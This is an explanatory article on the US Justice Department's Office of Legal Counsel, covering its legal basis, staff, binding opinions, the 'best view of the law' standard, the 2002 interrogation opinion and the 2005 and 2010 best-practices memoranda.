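# The Office of Legal Counsel's norms of independent advice and binding opinions, and their use as rules for AI legal judgment

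## What the Office of Legal Counsel is and what its opinions do

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC, or the Office) is a small unit of the United States Department of Justice. It gives legal advice to the President and to the agencies of the executive branch, the part of the federal government that carries out the laws. When an agency is unsure whether a law lets it do something, or when two agencies read the same law differently, an official can ask the Office. The Office gives its weightiest answers as opinions, which are signed memoranda that set out the legal reasoning. According to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*, agencies follow these opinions unless a higher authority overrules them.

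Unlike a court judgment, an opinion comes from lawyers who work for the President, whose plans they are often assessing. No judge hears the question, and nobody outside the government has a right to argue the other side.

The Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions on a wide range of subjects. Recent opinions on its website address a proposed military operation in Venezuela (dated December 23, 2025), public disclosure of supply-chain information when contaminated food makes people ill (October 26, 2026), and TikTok (July 16, 2026). The TikTok opinion, for example, interprets a statute that bans the app from government devices, along with any successor developed or provided by its Chinese parent, ByteDance, or by an entity ByteDance owns. TikTok's American business has since passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and the Office concluded that the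 ban no longer applies. Mike Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, thought a plain reading of the statute supported the opposite conclusion.

### From the Judiciary Act of 1789 to a Justice Department regulation

The Attorney General delegates to the Office the power it exercises. Congress created the post of Attorney General, now the head of the Department of Justice, in the Judiciary Act of 1789. The Act charged the Attorney General with conducting the government's cases in the Supreme Court and with giving "his advice and opinion upon questions of law" when the President required it or when the head of a department asked about a matter concerning that department.

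Early Attorneys General took the limits of that sentence seriously. In June 1818, in *Office of Attorney General*, William Wirt declined a request from someone who was neither the President nor a department head. He wrote that he personally wished to help but had no legal authority to, and he suggested that the correspondent try sending the question through the Navy or War Department.

The modern version of the duty is in Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which covers the courts and the Justice Department. Under section 511, the Attorney General must advise the President on questions of law when the President requires it. Section 512 lets the head of an executive department require the Attorney General's opinion on legal questions that arise in running that department. Section 513 requires the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to send their departments' legal questions to the Attorney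 General unless a statute assigns the question to another officer. Section 510 allows the Attorney General to delegate any of these functions to anyone else in the Justice Department.

None of those four sections mentions the Office of Legal Counsel. A regulation, section 0.25 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Office responsible for preparing the Attorney General's formal opinions, giving informal opinions and advice to agencies, and checking draft executive orders.

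*The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) dates the first formal delegation of opinion-writing to 1933, when the work went to an Assistant Solicitor General. A reorganization in 1950 abolished that post and moved its duties to a new Assistant Attorney General, whose unit was called the Executive Adjudications Division until the Attorney General renamed it the Office of Legal Counsel in 1953. Executive Order 12146, issued in 1979, added to the office's work. It encourages all agencies to submit their legal disputes with one another to the Attorney General, and requires agencies whose heads the President can dismiss at will to do so.

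Attorneys General created the Office by order, and under section 510 a future Attorney General could move its work elsewhere without asking Congress. The regulation lists the Office's tasks, but it contains no rule about how the lawyers should reach an answer and does not require agencies to accept it.

### Who works there, and who may ask

The President appoints the head of the Office with the Senate's consent. The current head, T. Elliot Gaiser, is a former Solicitor General of Ohio who took office on August 4, 2025, according to his Department of Justice profile. The Senate confirmed him 53 to 45, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Solicitor General Confirmed to Lead Key DOJ Advisory Office* (2025). A principal deputy and five other deputies serve under him. Some are political appointees, who usually leave with the administration that appointed them, and some are career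 officials. In November 2026, Boysen (2026) reported in *OLC Deputy Joins Post-Election DOJ Departures* that one deputy, Josh Craddock, had resigned during a series of departures from the Justice Department after the midterm elections.

The lawyers below the deputies are called attorney-advisers, and they can stay on when the President changes. Conor Clarke, one of the two scholars who traced the Office's history, held the job from 2017 to 2023, under Presidents of both parties. Mittal (2015), however, described the Office as staffed mainly by "generalist" lawyers who do not make their careers there.

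The Department of Justice's 2026 budget authorizes 47 positions for the Office, 39 of them for attorneys, up from 36 and 30 the year before. Actual staffing has been lower, at the equivalent of 26 full-time employees in 2025, including paralegals and clerks, according to the Department's *Summary of Requirements*. In October 2026 the Washington Post counted "two dozen or so lawyers", in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026). If both the budget and the newspaper are right, the Office has not yet filled many of its new positions. Its appropriation is $11.5 million, one of the smallest in the Department.

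Reusing past advice saves the Office's small staff a lot of time. The same budget papers describe a database of this advice as the starting point, and sometimes the ending point, of the lawyers' legal work. The database covers unclassified material. The Office was still seeking money for a classified counterpart, because it had no central electronic store of its classified documents and no easy way to search them.

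The person or agency that asks the question is called the requester. Requests come from the Counsel to the President (the White House's chief lawyer), from agencies, and from other parts of the Justice Department. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) retains a wider form of the restriction Wirt insisted on, ruling out advice to Congress, the courts, foreign governments and private parties.

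The President may dismiss the heads of some agencies only for a stated cause. The Office will answer questions from these agencies only if they first agree in writing to follow the answer, according to its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010). The condition makes sense because an agency head with job protection might otherwise request an opinion and ignore it if it was unfavorable. A head whom the President can dismiss at will has an obvious reason to follow the advice of the President's lawyers.

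### Opinions, informal advice and the review of orders

Formal opinions are the Office's best-known product. Each is a signed memorandum to the official who asked for it, setting out the question, the legal sources, the arguments on each side and a conclusion. The Office publishes some of them, often without publicity. In August 2026 it posted a 21-page opinion on whether executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold information from Congress, covers conversations with advisers outside the government. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo gives Trump playbook to shield outside advisers* noted that there was no press release, although the opinion could strengthen the President's position if his opponents in Congress investigated him.

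Much of the Office's advice is never written up as an opinion. The Office often answers by e-mail or in conversation, and under its 2010 memorandum these answers are also controlling, meaning that agencies are supposed to follow them. The published opinions therefore contain only part of what the Office has told the government it may do.

Form-and-legality review is a different job, in which the Office checks draft executive orders before the President signs them. An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. The Office checks whether the draft is in proper form and whether the law permits what it orders, and it can rewrite the text. The lawyers are working on someone else's document, often one the White House wants soon, and the result may be a corrected draft with no published reasoning.

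This review may no longer work as described. Clarke and Epps cite an April 2025 New York Times report that the second Trump administration had largely sidelined the Office in preparing executive orders. They write that the administration "appears" to have bypassed the normal process, and that a full assessment may have to wait. The Department's 2027 budget request still describes the Office as reviewing every executive order before release. Section 0.25 assigns this review to the Office but attaches no consequence to an order that a President signs without it.

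The Office also comments on whether bills before Congress are constitutional, reviews the Attorney General's orders, helps Justice Department lawyers with court cases, and advises agencies on how to respond when Congress demands information. It arbitrates legal disagreements between agencies as well, according to Department of Justice material on its functions, and it is most like a court in that role.

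### Why the Office's answer is often the last one

Many of the questions that reach the Office never come before a court, although American civics lessons teach that courts have the final say on what the law means.

The main obstacle is standing. Federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not give general advice. A person who sues must show that the challenged act caused them a concrete injury that a court order could repair. If the Office misread the statute in its TikTok opinion, and federal employees now have an app on their work phones that Congress meant to ban, it is hard to say who has been injured. A citizen who only wants the government to obey the statute has the same complaint as every other citizen, and courts turn such suits away. The same difficulty arises over many questions about how power is divided inside the government, and in military matters courts have further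 reasons to stay out. Clarke and Epps include a President's decision to send troops to Yemen among their examples of constitutional judgments the executive branch has to make, and they observe that courts are unlikely to have a say in many such cases.

Secrecy prevents other cases from reaching court. Much of the Office's national security work stays out of public view, as the Washington Post noted, and people cannot easily sue over a program they have never heard of. When the Office advises that a plan would be unlawful, the agency drops it, so no one is affected and no case arises in which a judge might have found the plan lawful.

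Even when someone sues, the policy may end before the courts finish reviewing it. In 2014 the Office approved part of President Obama's plan to defer the deportation of certain immigrants. A federal appeals court ruled against the plan. Its reasoning conflicted with the Office's opinion, though it did not address the opinion directly. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2016, which left that ruling in place without deciding the question. A later Attorney General, William Barr, withdrew the opinion.

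The Office also generally declines to give opinions on questions likely to come up in pending or imminent litigation, so the questions it answers tend to be ones that no judge is about to decide. According to its 2010 memorandum, the Office's advice may in effect be the "final word" on new issues that courts are unlikely to resolve.

There was a clear exception in 2026. On April 1 the Office concluded that the Presidential Records Act, the 1978 statute that makes a President's official records public property and requires their preservation, was unconstitutional, and it advised that President Trump need not comply. The American Historical Association sued. On May 20 Judge John Bates held that the Act was likely constitutional and found a substantial risk that officials were not preserving records. He ordered most staff of the Executive Office of the President to obey the Act from May 26,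 according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). Politico's report, quoted in Currier (2026), described the ruling as essentially nullifying the Office's opinion. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, so it did not finally settle the constitutional question. The opinion had also been in place for seven weeks by then, and records could have been discarded in that time.

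### What a norm is, and the five that matter here

Because courts often don't rule on the questions the Office answers, much depends on how its lawyers behave when nobody is checking. Statutes and regulations provide little guidance on this, so the lawyers rely on norms. A norm is a practice that people in a job follow and expect their colleagues to follow, although the law provides no penalty for breaking it.

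Justice Department regulations require employees to report serious misconduct by the Department's lawyers, including misconduct in giving legal advice, to an internal disciplinary office. A lawyer who knowingly misstates the law could be reported to that office. But a lawyer who sincerely leans too far toward what the White House wants has probably broken only a norm, and the consequences, if any, will be criticism, embarrassment, or a successor who withdraws the opinion.

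Five norms do most of the work:

1. The Office gives its best view of the law, meaning what its lawyers believe the law actually requires, and does not settle for an argument that a competent advocate could defend.
2. It reaches that view independently of the requester, even when the requester is the White House.
3. It follows written practices for accepting, drafting, reviewing and publishing opinions, which it set out in memoranda of 2005 and 2010.
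4. It respects executive precedent, the body of earlier opinions by Attorneys General and the Office, and ordinarily gives those opinions great weight.
5. Its opinions bind within the executive branch: agencies treat the legal question as settled unless the Attorney General, the President or a court decides otherwise.

Agencies are expected to treat the Office's opinions as binding, but in practice their willingness to do so depends on whether the Office's lawyers follow the other norms, which govern the lawyers' own work. An agency that has just lost an argument about its own statute has much less reason to accept the result if it suspects that the Office chose the answer first and then found arguments for it.

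## The "best view of the law" standard

The best view standard is meant to rule out that suspicion by having the Office's lawyers report what they believe the law requires. The weaker alternative, the advocate's standard, lets a lawyer approve an action if a reasonable legal argument supports it.

The best view standard and the advocate's standard give different answers only when the law is unclear. As Dawn Johnsen points out in *All the President's Lawyers* (2007), almost everyone agrees that a President must obey a clear law. But the Office usually gets questions on which the law is unclear, and someone in the government usually cares about the answer. If an agency has a decent argument for its plan but there is a better argument against it, an advocate would write up the decent argument, while a lawyer following the best view standard would tell the agency that the plan is not lawful.

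### Where the standard comes from

The standard is relatively recent. Robert Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General in 1940, thought the President should get the benefit of a reasonable doubt about the law, and that his lawyers should not act as judges. Jack Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*, credits the first full statement of the standard to a law review article that Randolph Moss published in 2000. Moss ran the Office at the end of the Clinton administration, and Goldsmith ran it in 2003 and 2004. Moss argued that the government's lawyers must interpret the law neutrally and as seriously as a court would, although they work within the executive branch's own traditions and try to further the administration's goals. He thought that choosing a merely reasonable reading over a more persuasive one was inconsistent with the concept of law.

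Four years later, Moss and eighteen other former lawyers of the Office signed Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues' *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (2004), a short statement of ten principles written after the press obtained the Office's 2002 opinion on interrogation and torture. The *Principles* call for "an accurate and honest appraisal of applicable law", even when that appraisal would get in the administration's way. Under the *Principles*, the Office should advise on "its best understanding of what the law requires" rather than settle for plausible arguments in support of whatever the client wants to do.

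One of the signers, David Barron, had been a junior lawyer in the Office in the 1990s. In 2010, as its acting head, he made the former employees' statement the Office's official position by putting the same phrase into a memorandum, where he contrasted it with "an advocate's defense" of a proposed action.

Most of the nineteen had served under President Clinton, but three of President George W. Bush's nominees also told senators that they broadly agreed with the document. Johnsen records that Alberto Gonzales, Timothy Flanigan and Steven Bradbury said this at confirmation hearings in 2005. Gonzales had received the interrogation opinion as White House Counsel, so the standard is apparently easy to endorse.

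Goldsmith stresses that Barron committed the Office to *its* best understanding of the law. Other competent lawyers could have a different one. The standard therefore concerns what the Office's lawyers honestly believe, even if not everybody would accept their answer.

### Judges and private lawyers

People often compare the Office to a court. Garrison (2013), in *The Opinions by the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel*, describes Attorney General opinions as historically "quasi-judicial". John McGinnis (1993), in *Models of the Opinion Function of the Attorney General*, counted forty-three published volumes of Attorney General opinions and sixteen of the Office's own, and thought their scope and variety rivaled those of the Supreme Court's opinions.

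Even so, the Office lacks a judge's neutrality. When it finds a plan unlawful, it is expected to look for a lawful way to achieve the President's goal, which a judge need not do. It may also give weight to the sitting President's legal views and to the executive branch's earlier opinions.

In another respect, the Office ought to be stricter than a court. A judge may dismiss a lawsuit because the plaintiff has no standing, without deciding whether the government broke the law. The 2004 Principles say the Office must not treat the prospect of such a dismissal as permission. The signers warned against equating "lawful" with "likely to escape judicial condemnation", and thought the Office should be especially careful when a lawsuit was unlikely.

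The contrast with private lawyers is easy to exaggerate, because a private lawyer who is advising a client already has a duty of candor. *Great Minds Think Alike* (Yin 2009) cites the American Bar Association's model rule that an adviser must exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. A criminal defense lawyer wins praise for ingenious arguments, but in that setting a prosecutor answers them and a judge decides.

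The President is in a different position from a private client after receiving legal advice. A company that hears "this is probably unlawful, but we could defend it" can take the risk and defend its action in court. The President has a constitutional duty to carry out the law faithfully, and the question may never reach a court.

The Office sometimes acts as an advocate. The Justice Department usually defends a challenged Act of Congress if there is any reasonable argument for it, and the Office helps develop those arguments. Under the 2004 Principles, the Office may do this as long as it makes clear that it is acting as an advocate, so that no agency mistakes a litigation argument for binding advice.

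### The argument for it

The case for the standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No court is likely to check the Office's answer.
2. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".
3. Officials will act on the answer as though it were the law.
4. So a merely arguable answer is not good enough.

The lack of judicial review is why the Office should be held to a higher standard than the Department's trial lawyers. In court, a judge hears an aggressive argument alongside the other side's, but without a judge it becomes the government's rule. Courts do sometimes review the Office's opinions, and a judge rejected its 2026 opinion on the Presidential Records Act within weeks. The case for a higher standard is somewhat weaker where review is likely, though officials can do a lot of damage before a court rules.

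The duty of faithful execution carries the most weight and is the most disputed. Johnsen thinks the duty rules out acting on readings that are plausible and convenient. Trevor Morrison, a legal scholar whom Goldsmith cites, sees nothing "constitutionally inevitable" about the best view standard and thinks the Office's job could be defined quite differently. Morrison seems right based on the text alone. "Faithfully" surely excludes pretending to believe something, but it doesn't specify how confident a lawyer must be before saying yes.

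The third premise is about deception. An official who reads that the law permits a program will assume that the lawyers believe it. Johnsen argues that if the Office passes off a merely plausible reading as its best one, it either misleads the President or, if he knows what it is doing, helps him evade his duty. But the Office could instead say openly that a reading is reasonable but not the best one. That would be honest, so anyone who objects to it has to rely on the President's duty.

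### Three objections

Robert Bauer, President Obama's White House Counsel in 2011, wants something close to that third possibility in national security crises. In *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, Bauer (2018) proposes that Presidents rely on reasonable readings of the law that their lawyers hold in good faith, provided that the government discloses the legal position and how its lawyers reached it. He studied the legal advice behind Roosevelt's 1940 transfer of destroyers to Britain and Kennedy's response to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In both cases, able lawyers worked their way to the conclusion the President needed.

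Bauer argues in part that hard legal questions often have no single best answer, or have one that is only barely the best. Disagreements that seem legal may really be about policy. Yin similarly notes that the idea of neutral legal analysis assumes liberals and conservatives would recognize the same answer as correct. Goldsmith concedes much of this. In its 2005 memorandum, the Office told its lawyers to focus on the Constitution's original meaning, but in the 2010 version it allowed a wider range of sources. Two honest lawyers, each following the memorandum in force at the time, could reach opposite conclusions about the best view of the law.

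The reply is that lawyers can disagree about which reading is best and still know whether they believe their own opinions. When the arguments are nearly balanced, they can say so. A reasonableness standard is also vague. Bauer thought the Obama administration's 2011 reading of the War Powers Resolution was reasonable, while Goldsmith thought it had serious weaknesses and other commentators were harsher. If lawyers under pressure will stretch any standard, it seems better to start from the stricter one.

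A reply to Bauer published by Lawfare argues that most national security work feels like a crisis to the people doing it, so an exception for crises would soon cover much more than Bauer intends. It defends the best view as a "regulative ideal", a standard lawyers aim for even when they miss it.

Another objection is that voters elect a President partly for his views on what the law means, so the Office's lawyers should not replace those views with their own. *Beyond Marbury* defends the executive branch's authority to interpret law on democratic and technocratic grounds, and argues that outcomes should depend on the commitments of the President and the people who work under him. This position has respectable precedents. Thomas Jefferson, for example, refused to prosecute anyone under the Sedition Act of 1798 because he thought it violated the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court agreed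 with him 163 years later, by Johnsen's count.

The best view standard can accommodate this if we distinguish a legal philosophy from a desired result. If a President believes that original meaning governs, the Office can apply that belief, but it must also do so when original meaning goes against what he wants. Johnsen likewise thinks that a President may overrule the Office because he honestly believes it got the law wrong, but not because he dislikes the consequences. One of her supporting arguments is now weaker, because it relied on courts' routine deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024.

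The last objection is that officials will stop asking the Office for advice if it is too strict. Something like this happened over Libya in 2011. The War Powers Resolution requires a President to end unauthorized "hostilities" after sixty days, and the deadline for the air campaign was May 20. The Pentagon's top lawyer suggested that air strikes could not lawfully continue past that date, and the acting head of the Office appeared to agree. Bauer and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, developed a theory that the bombing might not count as hostilities at all. Obama adopted the theory, and the strikes continued.

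The 2004 Principles recommend that the Office answer promptly and help the administration find lawful alternatives, so that officials are less tempted to avoid it. That would not have been enough over Libya, because the Pentagon's lawyer had already identified a legally safer course, pulling back to refueling and surveillance, and the President didn't want it.

A better reply is that approval is worth having only if the Office sometimes refuses it. A President who goes around the Office must also take responsibility for the legal theory himself, as Obama did. But that burden depends on people finding out. Goldsmith notes that, of the past crises Bauer examined, only the 1940 destroyer deal led the government to publish its formal legal position, and even that opinion was not candid. The objection therefore still largely holds when the whole episode stays secret.

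### What "best" means when no reading is likely to be right

The discussion so far has assumed that the lawyers know what it means for a view to be best. This can be unclear even when they agree on the strength of every argument, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agency wants to share a database with a private contractor. The Office's lawyers find three possible readings of the relevant statute and are sure that exactly one is correct. Reading A, which permits the sharing, has a 40% chance of being correct. Readings B and C, which forbid it for different reasons, have chances of 35% and 25%. The last column of the table concerns a later request to share the same data with another agency.

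| Reading | Chance it is correct | Sharing with the contractor | Sharing with another agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | permitted | permitted |
| B | 35% | forbidden | forbidden |
| C | 25% | forbidden | permitted |

If "best view" means the single most likely reading, the Office should choose A and approve the contractor plan. But the plan is lawful only if A is correct, so there is a 60% chance (35% plus 25%) that the Office would be approving something illegal. If "best view" instead means the most likely answer to the agency's question, the Office should add up the probabilities of the readings that lead to each answer and conclude that the plan is unlawful.

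The wording of the 2004 Principles fits the adding-up approach better. The Office is not to defend an action that it believes "is best viewed as unlawful", and a plan with a 60% chance of being illegal seems to qualify. Picking the single likeliest reading is also flawed because the result depends on how finely the lawyers divide the readings. Suppose someone notices that A is really two slightly different readings, at 22% and 18%. B is now the likeliest reading, and the Office has to forbid the plan, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it is lawful.

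Adding up has a problem of its own, which appears when the second request arrives. Readings A and C permit sharing with another agency, so the sharing is 65% likely to be lawful and the Office approves it. The Office has now forbidden the first plan and allowed the second, but only Reading C, the least likely of the three, supports both answers.

If the Office decides by adding up, it will get an average of 1.25 of the two questions right (0.60 plus 0.65), compared with 1.05 (0.40 plus 0.65) if it uses A for both. But its chance of getting both right is only 25%, compared with 40% if it uses A. An office that wants later opinions to build on earlier ones has some reason to prefer a single consistent reading.

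For a single question about whether an action is legal, adding up across readings seems the better interpretation of the standard, because the President's duty is to avoid breaking the law, whichever reading makes the action illegal. Either way, the Office should disclose the split, because an opinion that said only "the best reading of the statute permits this" would omit the fact the requester most needs to know.

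The advocate's standard avoids this problem, but only because the client's wishes would settle the answer and the percentages would hardly matter. Reading A, with a 40% chance of being correct, is plainly arguable, so the Office could approve the contractor plan. It could probably still do so if that chance fell to 20%. If the agency's leaders wanted a legal excuse for refusing the contractor, the Office could rely on B instead.

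Real lawyers rarely put numbers on their readings, and neither the 2004 Principles nor the 2010 memorandum contains a rule for combining them.

### The August 2002 interrogation opinion

The opinion that led to the 2004 Principles concerned a federal statute that makes it a crime for an American to commit torture outside the United States. The statute defines torture as an act by someone acting under color of law (with official authority) that is "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in his custody. The White House wanted to know how far interrogators of suspected terrorists could go. On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, the head of the Office, signed a fifty-page answer to Gonzales. John Yoo, a deputy on leave from his professorship at Berkeley, is generally understood to have written it.

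The statute doesn't define "severe pain", so Yoo and Bybee turned to federal statutes on emergency medical benefits that use the phrase. Those laws describe an emergency as a condition whose symptoms, "including severe pain", are bad enough that a sensible person would expect serious harm to health or to a bodily organ without immediate treatment. Yoo and Bybee concluded that pain amounts to torture only when it reaches the level that accompanies an injury such as "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions".

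Yin describes critics' objections to this reasoning. Rules about who qualifies for medical benefits are a strange guide to the limits of interrogation. Even if they were a good guide, the inference wouldn't follow, because the benefit laws mention severe pain as one sign that something dangerous may be happening and don't say that pain is severe only when an organ is failing. Someone with a kidney stone can be in severe pain while all his organs keep working.

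Yoo and Bybee narrowed the crime in other ways. In their reading, mental suffering counted only if it caused psychological harm lasting months or even years. An interrogator's precise objective had to be to inflict severe pain, and knowing that it would result was not enough. Yin considers their reading of intent reasonably solid because the statute says "specifically intended", but he doubts their use of a tax case to argue that even an unreasonable belief could excuse the interrogator.

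In the same opinion, Yoo and Bybee went well beyond definitions and argued that Congress could not constitutionally apply the torture law to interrogations that the President ordered as Commander in Chief. They added that if this argument failed, an interrogator might plead necessity or claim self-defense on behalf of the nation.

The worst omission was in the constitutional argument. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, who as Attorney General had wanted the President to have the benefit of the doubt, wrote in a famous concurrence that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Yoo and Bybee were advising on exactly that situation but never mentioned the case. Johnsen points out that they also did not discuss Congress's constitutional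 war powers, including the power to make rules for the armed forces.

In Yoo's defense, Yin points out that Walter Dellinger, who headed the Office under Clinton, had also left the steel case out of a 1995 opinion on sending troops to Bosnia. The comparison is awkward for Dellinger, whose name is first on the 2004 Principles. But it doesn't excuse Yoo, because Congress had made torture a crime and had been silent about the Bosnia deployment.

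The Office also seems to have skipped some of its usual checks. According to Johnsen, it apparently either never asked the State Department and the Justice Department's Criminal Division for their views or ignored those views. She also cites news reports that the CIA was using waterboarding and other harsh methods months before Bybee signed. If those reports were right, the Office was under pressure to approve what interrogators had already done, because a different answer could have exposed the interrogators to prosecution.

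### Withdrawal and replacement

Hardly anyone outside the government knew of the opinion for almost two years. Officials used it to silence colleagues who objected to extreme interrogation methods. Goldsmith, a conservative law professor whom Bush had appointed, took over the Office in October 2003 and concluded that the legal work was badly flawed. He withdrew the opinion in June 2004, after the press had published it, and resigned soon afterwards.

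His acting successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement on December 30, 2004, nine days after the nineteen former lawyers published their principles. Levin called torture abhorrent, dropped the comparison with organ failure, and wrote that no "good reason" could make torture legal under the statute. He left out the argument about the Commander in Chief without rejecting it. In a footnote, he wrote that the Office's earlier conclusions about interrogation would stand under the new analysis.

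People divide over that footnote in unexpected ways. Martin Lederman, a former lawyer in the Office and a strong critic of the 2002 opinion, thought the replacement did not significantly change what the CIA was authorized to do. Yoo agreed, writing in his memoir that the two opinions were "basically the same", except that his had offered interrogators clearer lines. If they are right, the Office corrected its reasoning but left the results largely unchanged.

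Yoo's broader defense is that he did the job he was given. He wrote that the Office analyzes what the law forbids and policymakers decide what to do within those limits. He had published academic work arguing for broad presidential war powers years before the September 11 attacks, which suggests that he believed at least the constitutional part of the opinion.

If the best view standard requires only sincerity, Yoo may have met it, which is a difficulty for the standard. The stronger charge against him is that he left out the opposing arguments. The 2004 Principles require the Office to deal fairly with the substantial arguments on every side of a question, and an opinion on presidential war powers that ignores the steel seizure case does not do that, whatever its author believed.

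### The misconduct inquiry

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, its internal disciplinary office, investigated for about five years. In its final report of July 2009, it found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by failing to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of the same duty. It planned to refer both men to their state bars, which can suspend a lawyer's license. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo was back at Berkeley.

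David Margolis, a senior career official in the Department, overruled those findings in January 2010, mainly because the investigators had not identified a clear and known standard that the lawyers had broken. He concluded that the two men had shown poor judgment, which falls short of misconduct under the Department's rules, and he blocked the referrals. He did not endorse their work, however, and worried that Yoo's sincere but extreme views of executive power had distorted his view of his duty to his client.

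Margolis's reasoning shows that the best view standard had little force as an unwritten tradition. In August 2002, more than two years before the 2004 Principles, the Office had published no rule requiring its lawyers to give their best view. Barron signed the 2010 memorandum six months after Margolis's decision. A future investigator could cite that memorandum, but would find it just as hard to prove that a lawyer did not believe his own opinion.

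## The written best-practices memoranda of 2005 and 2010

Steven Bradbury, the principal deputy then running the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote down its practices in a memorandum on May 16, 2005, about a year after the press published the 2002 interrogation opinion. The memorandum is five pages long and covers only formal written opinions. David Barron's six-page revision, issued on July 16, 2010, keeps much of Bradbury's wording. Both men were writing for the Office's own attorneys. One former attorney, Shaub (2026), recalls in *A New Low?* that he was given the memorandum when he started and advised to read it carefully.

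### From request to signature

Suppose the Labor Department wants to share a database with a private contractor. The Treasury, which supplied some of the records, thinks the statute forbids it, and Labor asks the Office for an opinion.

At least one deputy and one attorney-adviser read the request and decide whether the Office should answer it. They look for a focused question about something an official plans to do. If Labor had asked when agencies in general may share data with contractors, the two lawyers would probably want a narrower question, because officials can later apply a broad answer to facts the lawyers never considered. They also ask whether anyone needs the opinion. If Labor's leaders are about to drop the plan, the Office would be settling a point of law unnecessarily.

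The plan must also be for something the government has not yet done. If Labor had handed over the database last month, the Office would generally decline to say whether that was legal. Harold Koh, later the State Department's legal adviser during the Libya bombing, used the term "lock-in" for the danger that once the government has committed itself, its lawyers have to justify what it did. Clarke and Epps, who quote Koh, know of no public document in which the Office explains this rule. They suggest the Office may also want to avoid written findings of past illegality because these would help anyone suing the government.

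Labor then sends a detailed memorandum with its own legal analysis. The Office's lawyers are mostly generalists, so without Labor's help they could misread a statute that Labor's lawyers use every week. Clarke and Epps compare this step to an appeal, where the judges start from a lower court's reasoning. The Counsel to the President, the Attorney General and the Department's other senior offices don't have to send an analysis. This exemption is odd, because the Office is probably under the most pressure when the White House asks, as it did in 2002.

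Treasury writes a memorandum too. The Office expects each agency to let the other read its arguments, and takes replies when it needs them, so that each side can challenge the other's account. It may also consult agencies outside the dispute that know the subject. Bradbury gave the examples of the State Department for treaties and the Justice Department's Criminal Division for criminal statutes. The Office apparently either never sought or ignored the views of those two offices when it wrote the 2002 interrogation opinion. Barron kept the general practice but dropped the examples. Under both memoranda, the Office won't show a request to an outside agency unless the requester consents, so a requester that fears an outside agency's answer can keep that agency from seeing the request.

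The attorney-adviser and the deputy plan the research, set deadlines and write an early first draft, which should expose weaknesses in the argument while there is still time to fix them. They have to present both sides fairly and address any reasonable counterargument, even one that neither agency raised. They also avoid calling either agency the loser.

A second deputy then checks the draft against the statutes, main cases, earlier opinions and both agencies' memoranda. A fresh reader is more likely to see an argument's flaws than people who have spent weeks on it. The draft then goes to the head of the Office, the remaining deputies and any colleague with relevant expertise. They may notice a conflict with advice the earlier readers didn't know about.

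Paralegals check every citation so that agencies don't follow a misquoted case. The two deputies and the attorney-adviser sign a control sheet to record their approval, and the Office prints the opinion on bond paper for signature. Staff file the opinion with the original request, the agencies' memoranda and any obscure sources, because a lawyer reconsidering it years later might not otherwise know what the Office had been told.

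The Office's April 2026 opinion on the Presidential Records Act suggests that a draft can pass through this process with a major omission. The Office argued for 52 pages that Congress had no power to pass the statute, but never mentioned the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property. Shaub points out that the Justice Department had relied mainly on that clause in the 1970s, when it defended an earlier statute covering President Nixon's records. The Department's lawyers had to give the clause its own section when they defended the 2026 opinion in court.

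Shaub accepts that there are arguments for reading the clause narrowly, so the omission doesn't prove the conclusion was wrong. But a competent search should have found the clause, and a second deputy should have asked about it. Shaub thinks the Office either rushed the opinion or distorted the analysis to reach the result it wanted. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the Office keeps the control sheet and any agency memoranda in its own files.

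### What Barron changed

Barron described his memorandum as an update. The steps above are nearly the same in both versions, and the main differences are in the surrounding text.

| Subject | 2005 (Bradbury) | 2010 (Barron) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice covered | Formal written opinions | Principles for all advice; detailed steps for formal opinions only |
| Aim | "the correct answer on the law" | The Office's "best understanding of what the law requires", as opposed to an advocate's defense |
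| Constitutional questions | Mainly the text and its original meaning, with precedent and practice often highly relevant to presidential power | Text, history, structure, purpose, and both judicial and executive precedent |
| Draft opinions | Usually go to the Department's leaders and the requesting agency | Ordinarily stay inside the Office, which may share part or all of a draft |
| What is controlling | The Office's "opinions", subject to the President's constitutional authority | The Office's "advice", including oral advice and e-mail |
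| Too little time | No duty to disclose it | Lawyers ask for more time or disclose that their review was limited |

The "best understanding" sentence departs less from the 2005 memorandum than it appears to, because Bradbury had already told the lawyers to provide the correct answer. He also praised candid and independent advice, but as a reputation the Office had earned, whereas Barron wrote that the Office "must" give it. Barron's main addition was to explicitly rule out an advocate's defense.

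Clarke and Epps doubt that the change in constitutional sources mattered much in practice, though it looks partisan because Bradbury served a Republican President and Barron a Democratic one. William Barr, who headed the Office under a Republican President, relied heavily on court decisions and past practice in a 1989 opinion on how Congress encroaches on the executive branch. He did not mention originalism, the theory that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when the public adopted it. Walter Dellinger, writing for the Clinton administration in 1996, relied expressly on the original understanding of the separation of powers. Clarke and Epps attribute the lack of a clear partisan divide partly to career lawyers who stay when Presidents change, and to agencies that would find sudden shifts in method disruptive. Their evidence comes from published opinions, so the unpublished ones could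 differ.

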